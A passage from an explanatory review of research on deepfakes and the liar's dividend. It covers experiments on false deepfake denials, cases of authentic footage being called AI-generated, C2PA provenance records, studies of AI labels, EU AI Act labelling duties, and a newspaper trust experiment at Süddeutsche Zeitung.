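Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that Schiff and colleagues had dismissed video too soon. In early 2024, Grohmann's team showed people in Germany an authentic clip of one of two American state politicians talking with slurred speech and long pauses. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. The researchers excluded careless answers, leaving 182 participants.

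Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated the video from 1 (not technically manipulated) to 7 (technically manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| | Leadership, after deepfake claim | Leadership, after apology | Manipulation, after deepfake claim | Manipulation, after apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas politician | 4.39 | 2.97 | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Connecticut politician | 4.07 | 3.01 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

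People rated politicians who falsely called the video a deepfake more than a point higher. People who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the video was manipulated, and those who thought so rated the politician higher. Grohmann and colleagues conclude that the false claim worked partly by making people doubt the video.

However, doubt about the clip explains only about a sixth of the effect by the study's own estimate, or 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings. The true share may be larger, because a single rating is a noisy measure of belief. But it may be smaller if people who already thought well of a politician were readier to call the video fake.

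Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted it. Both politicians were rated close to the middle of the leadership scale when they claimed the video was a deepfake, and a point below the middle when they apologised. Since nobody in the experiment saw the video without a reply, we can't tell whether lying raised the ratings or confessing lowered them.

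Even people who had just read the politician's apology were, on average, undecided about whether the Texas clip was manipulated. They may have suspected that somebody had slowed it down, or taken the question about manipulation as a hint that it was.

### Weighing the two

The experiments conflict less than their headline findings suggest, because they compared a false deepfake claim with different alternatives. Schiff and colleagues mostly found no gain over staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues found a large gain over confessing. Both results could hold for the same politician and the same video.

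But the choice of comparison can't be the whole explanation. When Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology, the claim's advantage was only 0.10 standard deviations, and that was for text, where denials work better. The German difference was about one standard deviation. The kind of scandal may matter. Being drunk in the legislature bears directly on fitness to lead, which is what Grohmann and colleagues measured. Schiff and colleagues used scandals over offensive remarks and asked whether people would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

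Familiarity could also have played a part. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants found half of Schiff and colleagues' videos somewhat familiar, and it is harder to talk people out of something they have seen before. But the text reports covered the same four scandals, so familiarity explains the weak results for video only if watching a clip reminds people of a scandal more than reading about it does. The German sample had the opposite limitation, because participants mostly did not know the politicians, could not vote for them and had no party loyalty to them. About 63% were students, and the average age was 30.

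Schiff and colleagues provide stronger evidence on whether a deepfake claim works better than saying nothing, because they had far more participants and tested it directly, but their evidence is also older. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. A deepfake claim helped against video only in the November 2022 experiment, which took place just after an election and used a more attentive group, so greater awareness is only one possible reason. Schiff and colleagues warned in a piece for Brookings that false deepfake claims might work better as awareness grows. Both teams collected their data before anyone could generate a realistic video from a sentence.

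A decisive replication would use current, authentic video that participants had not seen, and would randomly assign whether the politician responded with silence, a plain denial, a deepfake claim or an apology. It would recruit people who could vote for the politician and ask them separately about belief and support. It would need about 800 people per group to reliably detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, and nearly 1,600 per group to detect a gain of 0.10. The German experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.42 or larger.

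Half the participants should see a fabricated video instead, with the same four responses. If every clip is authentic, every successful denial counts as a harm, but an innocent politician needs denials to work. A deepfake claim that raised doubt about both kinds of video equally would be spreading general scepticism, whereas one that raised more doubt about the fabricated videos would be helping listeners somewhat in telling them from authentic ones.

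### Authentic footage that people called AI

In May 2025, an Associated Press (AP) camera in Hanoi filmed two red-sleeved arms pushing the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in the face as he stood in the doorway of his plane. His wife, wearing red, then appeared behind him. According to RTÉ's *In the age of AI, is doubt becoming a political strategy?*, a senior adviser first suggested to reporters that the video might be AI-generated. The AP then published the footage in full, and the president's office accepted that it was genuine. Michigan Public's *A video of the French president's wife shoving him went viral* (2025) reported that the office then described the moment as the couple "having a laugh".

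The denial lasted about a day because a known news agency had filmed the scene and could publish the whole recording and vouch for it. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told RTÉ that she did not know whether the adviser was covering something up or honestly thought the clip must be fake. The denial would be an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend only if the adviser was covering something up.

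Some people who sympathised with Alex Pretti dismissed a real video of him as fake. Federal agents shot and killed Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. A few days later, the outlet The News Movement released video from 13 January that showed him shouting at federal agents and kicking out the tail light of their vehicle. Trump and his supporters shared it as proof that Pretti was violent. *“That's AI” (It Isn’t)* collects comments from people who called the video fabricated, often with complete certainty, but it doesn't show how common this reaction was.

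They had some grounds for suspicion, because an AI-"enhanced" still of the shooting had already gone viral. It showed a headless agent and what some viewers thought was a gun in Pretti's hand. Frame-by-frame review of the original videos showed that an agent had disarmed him by then.

Several kinds of evidence, of differing strength, settled the question. The BBC noted the same coat, facial hair and gait, and a facial recognition tool gave a 97% match, according to Mediaite's *BBC Confirms Authenticity of Viral Video*. These matches help identify the man but are much weaker evidence that the video was authentic, because a good deepfake of Pretti would match his face too. A second recording was stronger evidence of authenticity, because Max Shapiro, a local lawyer who witnessed the confrontation, filmed it independently.

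The family's confirmation was also important evidence. Snopes reported that Pretti's relatives and their lawyer confirmed the videos, and Fortune (2026) carried an AP report that he had told his family about the confrontation. The footage helped people who wanted to justify his death, so his relatives had a motive to deny it and no motive to vouch for a fake.

Authentic video did not convince everyone that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was alive. During the war with Iran in March 2026, social media users claimed that he had died and that a broadcast that seemed to show him with six fingers was AI-generated. PolitiFact found that he had five fingers on each hand throughout. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself drinking coffee near Jerusalem and spreading his fingers for the camera. The café confirmed the visit to Reuters and supplied photographs and surveillance footage,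 but The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) describes continuing doubt online.

The café's material was better evidence than another video from Netanyahu's office could be, because the café filmed independently with its own cameras. AI detectors made matters worse. According to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»*, one detector rated the café video "96.9% AI", but others contradicted it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, also says three videos failed to end the argument because of faulty AI tools and misused forensic techniques.

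### Why a free denial should count for little

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability: the chance, from a viewer's position, that a recording is fake even though it has passed a check. Suppose a share *b* of recordings without a provenance record are fabricated, and a detector flags a share *s* of the fakes and *f* of the authentic ones. For a recording that it doesn't flag, Bayes' rule gives

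chance of being fake = b(1 − s) ÷ [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If a detector performs like the average AI model on the evidence photos (*s* = 44%, *f* = 0), the chance that a recording it passes is fabricated is again about 6% when 10% of recordings are fabricated, and 36% when half are. This doubt exists before the accused says anything, and a liar can exploit it.

A denial should add to that doubt only if people are more likely to deny fabricated recordings than authentic ones. Its likelihood ratio is the chance that a person would call a fabricated recording fake, divided by the chance that they would call an authentic one fake. Suppose we start from the 6% chance above, and 95% of the victims of fabricated recordings call them fake.

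| Guilty people who also claim "fake" | Likelihood ratio of the claim | Chance that the recording is fake after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 11% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 38% |

If lying has no consequences, nearly everyone caught on an authentic recording will say it is fake, so listeners learn nothing from the claim. Yet in the experiments the claim often worked. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that people accept what they are told by default, and that participants did so with the politician's statement about the video. Participants also had no way to check the claim and never saw it disproved, except in the one experiment with a fact-check.

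Outside an experiment, each false denial that listeners see exposed gives them a reason to treat the next denial as closer to the first row of the table. In September 2025, Trump told reporters that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was "probably AI-generated". Hours earlier, a White House official had said that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, according to *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025). Newsday reported that Trump also said he might "have to just blame AI" if something really bad happened. A listener who remembers this has good reason to give little weight to his next claim that a video is fake.

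Punishment works on the liar's side of the calculation. Compared with staying silent, a false denial pays on average only if

(chance of escaping exposure × gain) > (chance of exposure × loss)

If guilty people lose no support when a lie is exposed, lying is worth trying however likely exposure is. If they would lose twice as much support from exposure as they would gain from a successful lie, lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes one in three. Guilty people would then call real recordings fake less often, and the remaining claims of fakery would deserve more belief, as in the table's last row. Innocent people would benefit most. Falsely calling one video fake also makes a true denial of the next less convincing. Macron's office had an interest in keeping its denials believable, since weeks before the Hanoi video a disinformation campaign had falsely accused him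 of handling a bag of cocaine.

The Sudanese case fits this account. Mohamed found that about 16% of the reasons in the distrustful comments concerned distrust of the politician, including his existing reputation. The most common reason, at 35%, was that AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now, so people have to rely more on reputation.

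No experiment has yet followed the same audience through repeated false denials, and Grohmann and colleagues list this as an open question. Punishment can damage the reputation of a president or a mayor, but most of the people who called the Pretti and Netanyahu videos fake were ordinary social media users, who lost almost nothing when they turned out to be wrong.

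## What labels and provenance records do to belief

Reputation does little to restrain ordinary social media users, so platforms and lawmakers have also tried attaching information about a picture's origin to the picture.

Labels and provenance records provide three kinds of information that are easy to confuse. An AI label means that somebody used AI to make or alter an item. A label such as "Misleading" or "False" is a verdict on the claim. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about who or what made the file and any later changes to it.

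An AI-generated picture that illustrates a true news report calls for an AI label but no warning that it is misleading. A real photo of an old flood calls for that warning if its caption names the wrong city. A provenance record could show that a camera took the photo years before the flood the caption describes.

### How a Content Credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for provenance records, known as Content Credentials. A news photo taken with a camera that supports the standard goes through these steps:

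1. The camera writes a list of statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. An AI image generator would instead record that software made the picture.
2. The camera calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. The camera signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. It also attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches for the owner of the key.
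4. The signed record travels inside the file. If an editor crops the photo, editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed record of the crop and links it to the original record.
5. A platform or a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It then checks the signature with a matching public key, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

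The hashes no longer match if somebody alters the picture without adding a new record, and the signature fails if somebody rewrites the statements. A forger could sign a false record with another key, but would also need a certificate from a trusted authority.

A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key signed the statements it contains about that exact file, but not that the statements are true or that the scene was what it seemed. A camera with Content Credentials would have signed the Yorkshire fairy photographs, because the cardboard fairies were in front of the lens.

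Credentials are also easy to lose. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that a screenshot doesn't keep them, and that platforms that don't support the standard may remove them. Some AI companies also use watermarks, faint patterns in the image that software can detect. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but LeeYouk (2026) notes in *Unspectacular Feed* that manipulating the image can prevent detection.

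### What a missing record means

The more common camera records are among authentic pictures, the more strongly a missing record suggests that a picture is fabricated. The table covers a hypothetical case in which 10% of pictures are fabricated and none of those has a valid camera record.

| Authentic pictures that reach viewers with a camera record | Likelihood ratio of a missing record | Chance that a picture without a record is fabricated |
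|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 10.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 95% | 20 | 69% |

As long as few pictures have provenance records, a missing record is almost no evidence of whether a picture is authentic. If nearly all authentic pictures had them, a missing record would be good grounds for suspicion, though it would also count against people who use old cameras or delete records to protect themselves.

Valid camera records are useful even while they are rare, because they are hard to forge. Höltervennhoff and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which has begun adding the note "Captured with a camera" to videos whose C2PA data supports it.

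### AI labels and true claims

AI labels can lower belief in true content as well as false. In 2024, Altay and Gilardi found that people considered news headlines less credible when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were accurate. *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, explains that this was partly because readers took the label to mean that AI had done all the work.

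Later experiments with text had mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar effect in a representative sample of British adults, though with few wider consequences. But in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-generated arguments about public policies, which shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling them that AI had written an argument did not significantly change how persuasive it was or how accurate they thought it was, although 92% of those given an authorship label believed the label.

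The difference may come from the kind of text. Readers can weigh the reasons in a policy argument no matter who wrote it, but they usually have to take a headline on trust.

AI disclosure labels can make misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. According to The Debrief, Lin and Zhang found this in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, where they tested the labels on science posts with 433 people.

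Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran the most informative test with images, because they varied the image's origin separately from the claim's truth. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and on no others. Another saw a third of the images mislabelled, with labels missing from some AI images and added to some human-made ones.

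Compared with people who saw no labels, those in the two groups with labels:

- rejected more of the false claims that came with AI images;
- believed fewer of the true claims that came with AI images;
- believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images.

People correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the images were labeled (84.9%) than when they were not (82.1%). But their overall sensitivity to whether claims were true fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, a drop that only just reached statistical significance.

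Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. This could not help them tell true claims from false ones in this experiment, because AI images accompanied equal numbers of each, but it might help in a feed where AI images mostly accompany false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they made their own by rewriting the captions of false ones. The harm to true claims therefore depends on how often honest people illustrate their posts with AI.

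People also doubted that the labels were complete. In the group with perfect labelling, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. Even so, about 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

A label's effects don't necessarily spread beyond the picture. In *Perceptions of AI-Generated Profile Pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that disclosing the use of AI lowered 817 American adults' ratings of a profile picture's quality but did not, on average, reduce their trust in the person pictured. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a news agency photo or a similar AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and people were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

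### Whether "AI-generated" and "Misleading" differ

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared "AI-generated" labels with "Misleading" labels in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users six authentic news photos and six AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether each event had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label. The "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label by 0.28.

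However, the text under the "Misleading" label also disclosed that the post contained AI-generated media. Both groups therefore learned that AI was involved, so the experiment did not test the effect of a warning alone. Stronger wording may still matter. In an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, cited by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27.

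### Whether unlabelled items gain credibility

People interpret a label partly by its context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues used Airbnb profiles written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

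When only some items in a feed have labels, a missing label can also affect belief. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting fact-checking warnings on some headlines slightly raised people's belief in the rest. They called this the "implied truth effect". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered belief in the labeled headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in the others by 0.011.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar effect for pictures: seeing labels on some AI images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019 on the same scale, about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled images. The rise was 0.024 for authentic photos and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The smaller rise could be due to chance, and the study was too small to establish that the two differed. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines.

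Some increase in trust in unlabelled pictures is reasonable. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the nine unlabelled pictures were AI images. Someone who knew this, but could not otherwise tell the pictures apart, should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was authentic from 50% to 67%. Participants were not told how many AI images had labels, so their much smaller shift was not necessarily a mistake.

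The same reasoning shows how much a missing label should change belief elsewhere. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pictures are fabricated, and that platforms put an AI label on 33 of those and on no authentic ones. Of the 967 unlabeled pictures, 67 are fabricated, so a missing label lowers the chance that a picture is fabricated from 10% to about 7%. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

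| Fabricated pictures that get a label | Chance that an unlabelled picture is fabricated, if 10% of all pictures are | The same chance, if 50% of all pictures are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 33% | 7% | 40% |
| 61% | 4% | 28% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% |

Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in a study that LeeYouk cites. The platforms labelled 61% of the test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, but only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in the auditors' sample. At that rate, a missing label is very weak evidence that a post is authentic.

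Labelling authentic items might reduce the implied truth effect, which disappeared when Pennycook and colleagues added "verified" labels to some headlines. But *Human-made vs. AI-generated* found that people thought short-form content labelled "human-made" had taken no more effort than unlabelled content, while they thought content labelled "AI-generated" had taken less. Viewers seem to assume that a person made something unless they learn otherwise. The study did not measure whether people believed what the content showed, so "human-made" labels could still help them judge authenticity.

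### Credits instead of a single label

A yes-or-no AI label does not distinguish a small colour correction from a wholly invented scene. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after users complained that it wrongly flagged their images. LeeYouk tested a more detailed alternative, a social media feed where creators credit AI's part in each picture. They can list the techniques they used and why, attach the source image and mark the altered areas. Each creator's profile shows how often they have disclosed AI use, so honest disclosure can build a reputation.

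Fifteen creators each uploaded three pictures about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers each judged nine posts on the same subject. Fourteen of the viewers said the profile information influenced their trust, but a good disclosure did not necessarily make them trust the picture. For an AI image of a world leader, they gave the disclosure an average comfort rating of 3.53 out of 5 and the picture's authenticity 1.73. Both ratings make sense, because admitting that a scene is invented gives viewers a reason to trust the creator and disbelieve the scene.

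The credits were often unreliable. One creator selected "audio cleanup" for all three still images. For a picture that came with no original image or chat link, nine of the 15 creators attached source images anyway, and three attached links to AI chats about other pictures. These were misunderstandings by people who had no reason to lie. The study had no comparison group without credits, so it cannot show that credits made viewers more accurate.

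### Why knowing that a video is fake may not be enough

A label can convince viewers that a video is fake without removing its influence. Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber studied this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In 2021 they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and showed each either a genuine political address or a deepfake, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, sympathising with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

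Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. It fell most among people who had supported the politicians, partly because opponents already rated them low. Fact-checks made people believe the deepfakes less but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and media literacy warnings had almost no effect.

A minority who believed the video could account for some of the loss, so low average belief does not prove that disbelievers changed their opinions. The fact-checks make it less likely that believers account for all of the loss, because reducing belief should then have reversed some of it.

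Researchers surveyed participants again two and five days after the start, and most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. A fake released months before an election might therefore do little lasting harm, while one released the day before could still lose the candidate votes. Seeing the video twice increased the damage among Americans, so a fake that keeps circulating may also have a longer effect.

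Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, separately analyzed people who accepted that a video was fake. In two of their experiments, participants watched an invented local official admit taking a bribe. In another, they watched an invented vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The table shows how many judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

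| Video | No warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (2023) | 86% | 47% |
| Official, authentic recording of an actor (2023) | 90% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake (2024) | 88% | 56% |
| Influencer, authentic recording of an actor (2024) | 83% | 79% |

The warning had a large effect on how people judged the deepfakes, but the videos still had a great deal of influence. Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the people who had been warned and believed the video was a deepfake still relied on it to judge the person guilty. By comparison, when background noise hid the official's confession, only 10% judged him guilty on the basis of the video. A false label on the authentic recording of the official also protected a man who had confessed on camera.

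The invented stories make these results hard to interpret. Participants knew little about either character beyond what the video showed. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, whom a viewer can call a murderer without mistaking the film for a documentary. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

In each of two experiments, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*) had 1,250 British participants read about an invented hit-and-run crash. Most then saw a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Warnings lowered these viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed above those of participants who had read only the written account.

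In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness sought publicity and had fraud convictions. The video still had about half as much effect on those who heard this and received a warning as on those who received no warning and heard that the witness was a respected doctor.

Some remaining influence was reasonable, because the warning described the content only as "likely to be false". Spearing and colleagues also suggest that participants kept relying on the accusation because rejecting it left a gap in the story, with no other suspect to fill it. A label that identifies a fake does not provide another explanation.

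### What EU law now requires

Despite this mixed evidence, the EU now requires labelling by law. Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, it covers AI systems that interact with people, synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

Two of its duties matter most for evidence. Companies that provide AI generators must mark their output in a form that software can read, and "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems, must disclose deepfakes to viewers. Deployers must also label AI text on matters of public interest, according to Dastra, a compliance software company. Usercentrics, another software company, notes an exemption for content that a person has reviewed before publication. The rules for deepfakes are lighter for works that are clearly artistic,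 fictional or satirical.

The EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, but the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) notes that it did not postpone Article 50 as a whole. The exception was a grace period, now over, for the machine-readable marks. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. The European Commission has published guidelines and endorsed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

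The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Net Influencer finds it unclear how the definition applies to individual creators who use someone else's AI tool. A larger problem is that people who make fakes to deceive have the strongest reason to ignore the duty or remove the marks.

Suppose that 1,000 pictures include 60 harmless AI illustrations and 40 deceptive AI fakes. If 90% of the illustrations and 10% of the fakes get a label, 58 of the 100 AI pictures are labelled, but only four of those are fakes. The other 36 fakes are among the 942 unlabelled pictures, so an unlabelled picture has a 3.8% chance of being a deceptive fake, compared with 4% if nobody had labelled anything.

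## Why people fall back on sources they already know

A viewer who can't judge a picture by looking at it, and finds no informative label, can still consider who published it, which often matters more than anything in the picture. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 pictures in a careful newspaper is fabricated, compared with 300 in 1,000 from anonymous accounts. The table shows how much an untrained viewer's judgment adds, using the error rates that Tan and colleagues measured on evidence photos.

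| Publisher | Chance that the picture is fabricated, before looking | After the viewer judges it "fake" | After the viewer judges it "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful newspaper | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Anonymous accounts | 30% | 44% | 19% |

An anonymous picture that looks real is still about 100 times as likely to be fabricated as a newspaper picture that looks fake.

To judge how far to trust a report, readers need to know the publisher's track record. Few do, so many go by familiarity. Jim Egan, lead author of a 2026 survey of news audiences, said that people largely still trust the news providers they know best (University of Oxford, 2026). Familiarity is a reasonable substitute only if readers learn about an outlet's mistakes and would notice over years of reading if it were careless.

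### How demand for a newspaper can rise while trust in it falls

The economist Filipe Campante reasoned that trustworthiness should become more valuable as it becomes scarcer, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) modeled this idea and tested it on newspaper readers.

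In the model, each outlet gives readers a signal about what happened, and the signal contains some noise. The variance of outlet *i*'s signal is σᵢ, and readers want an outlet less as its σᵢ rises. AI-generated misinformation adds an amount Δ to the noise everywhere, but a trustworthy outlet can keep some of it out:

ordinary outlet: σ becomes σ + Δ

trustworthy outlet: σ becomes σ + αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1

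Here α is the share of the new noise, Δ, that gets past the outlet's checks. If every outlet let in all of the new noise, demand for high-quality outlets would fall. But if α is low enough, demand for a trustworthy outlet rises, because its competitors get worse faster than it does.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers, on the simple assumption that readers compare outlets by the ratio of their noise.

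| | Careful paper's noise | Rival's noise | Rival's noise ÷ paper's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After AI, if neither keeps any new noise out | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| After AI, if the paper keeps out half | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| After AI, if the paper keeps out 90% | 1.4 | 8 | 5.7 |

In the last row, the paper is less accurate than before, so readers are right to trust it less, but they have more reason than before to choose it over the rival. In the row above, the paper is better at checking than its rival, but its position relative to the rival still worsens. Under this assumption, that position improves only if α is below σ(paper) ÷ σ(rival), which is one quarter here.

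Campante and colleagues also extend the model to let outlets choose their prices and how much they spend on checking. Better outlets then spend more on checking, and the most trustworthy ones can raise their prices and still sell more. Reliable news may therefore become both more valuable and harder to afford.

The model depends on readers knowing which outlets are reliable. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) drop that assumption. In their model, people differ in how well they can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and AI can change that ability. A reader who can't tell a careful outlet from a careless one has no reason to prefer the careful one, however low its α is.

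### The experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung

Campante and colleagues worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a respected Munich newspaper that broke the Panama Papers story and had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works there. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited people to take a short quiz, emailing its subscribers and showing a pop-up window to 1% of visitors to its website. Of the 17,199 people who took it, all but 1,004 were subscribers.

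The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. One group saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated picture, and had to say whether the left, the right, both or neither was AI-generated. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they were taken in.

The AI group got 28% of its answers right, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. More than a third of the group got all three pairs wrong, and about one person in 40 got all three right. The control group got 88% right.

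| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about disinformation | up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in SZ, on a scale with a maximum of 3 | down 0.02 points, from 2.91 |
| Amount people said they would pay for a subscription | no clear change |
| Daily visits to SZ, first three days | up 2.5% |
| Daily visits to SZ, days 16 to 20 | up 0.7%, within the margin of error |
| Share still subscribing after five months | up about 1 percentage point |

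Trust in Germany's public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok also fell slightly. The fall for SZ was equivalent to about one reader in 50 lowering their rating by one point.

The estimated fall in trust was 0.1 standard deviations in the working paper of the same title (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) and 0.05 in the July 2026 presentation. Much of the difference may come from the method of calculation. In the 2026 results, trust in each outlet fell by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, but a participant's average rating across all the outlets fell by about 0.09.

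These figures only weakly support the model's explanation. If readers had concluded that SZ was better than its competitors at keeping fakes out, trust in SZ should have fallen noticeably less than trust in the others. In standard deviations, it fell about as much. In points, it fell less than half as much as trust in *Bild*, but participants rated SZ so near the top of the scale and X so near the bottom that it is difficult to compare declines between outlets.

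The effect on subscriptions is the most valuable result for the newspaper, which the researchers estimate would gain about €456,000 a year. After five months, roughly 3% of the AI group had cancelled, compared with 4% of the control group. That is a difference of fewer than 40 subscribers among the 6,158 people analysed. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance, but its timing is odd, because the effect on visits had largely faded within three weeks and the gap in cancellations only became clear in the third month. Perhaps people rarely think about a subscription until a payment is due. Even so, a three-question quiz is a small cause for a decision made months later, and the result needs replication.

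The team surveyed a different sample in February 2026 and found no lasting effect on concern. The estimate was −0.02 standard deviations, and the margin of error ruled out anything close to the original 0.31. Trust in the outlets did not change measurably either, but these respondents rated SZ 2.997 out of 3 on average, so their trust had almost no room to rise.

A much larger follow-up could settle some of this. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), by Campante and colleagues, was to include about 100,000 SZ subscribers, a number later raised to 150,000. One third would get an email with an article that taught them to spot deepfake videos and included a quiz, one third would get an email with a different SZ article, and one third would get no email. The trial ended in October 2025, but neither the registration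 nor the July 2026 presentation includes its results.

With 50,000 people in each group, the trial could detect a difference in cancellations as small as 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. It may need that precision because many subscribers will not have opened the email. It also tests something more useful than the first experiment, because the newspaper shows readers they have a problem and also offers them help.

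### Whether the result applies to other people

About 94% of the experiment's participants already subscribed to SZ, so they had an obvious source to turn to when they worried about fakes. Nearly half were 60 or older. The results therefore may not support the hopeful reading that fakes will send people back to good journalism. Price (2025) drew roughly that conclusion in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, written for Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers.

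Differences between heavy and light readers in the study hint at how other people might respond. Heavy readers, who averaged more than 11 visits a day, increased their visits by about 2%. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, showed no change. But the margin of error for light readers was about 20% of their usual visits in either direction, so they may have responded as strongly as heavy readers or not at all. The study's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), shows that the researchers planned this comparison in advance.

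Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) ran a Dutch experiment with a broader public, reported in *Generative AI and Disinformation*. They expected alarming news about AI to make people uncertain and lead them to turn to journalism for verified information. In June 2023 they randomly assigned 658 adults to six groups of about 110. Five groups read a news article about generative AI, each in a different tone (neutral, reassuring, hopeful, pessimistic or alarmist). The sixth group read an article about older workers.

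People who read the alarmist article trusted journalism 0.44 points less than the control group did on a seven-point scale. The pessimistic article lowered trust by 0.35 points. The second result is fragile because the study compared five articles with the control, and more comparisons make a chance difference more likely. Neither article made people more uncertain about which news pictures were real, or more inclined to read or pay for journalism.

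The Dutch and German results may not conflict. SZ readers also trusted news less after the quiz, and they did not say they would pay more for it. The increase appeared only in records of what they did. Dobber and colleagues had no such records, and they asked about journalism in general, whereas the German researchers measured visits to one newspaper that participants already liked. Readers can think less of the press as a whole and still keep reading a newspaper they like.

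### Where people go to check a story

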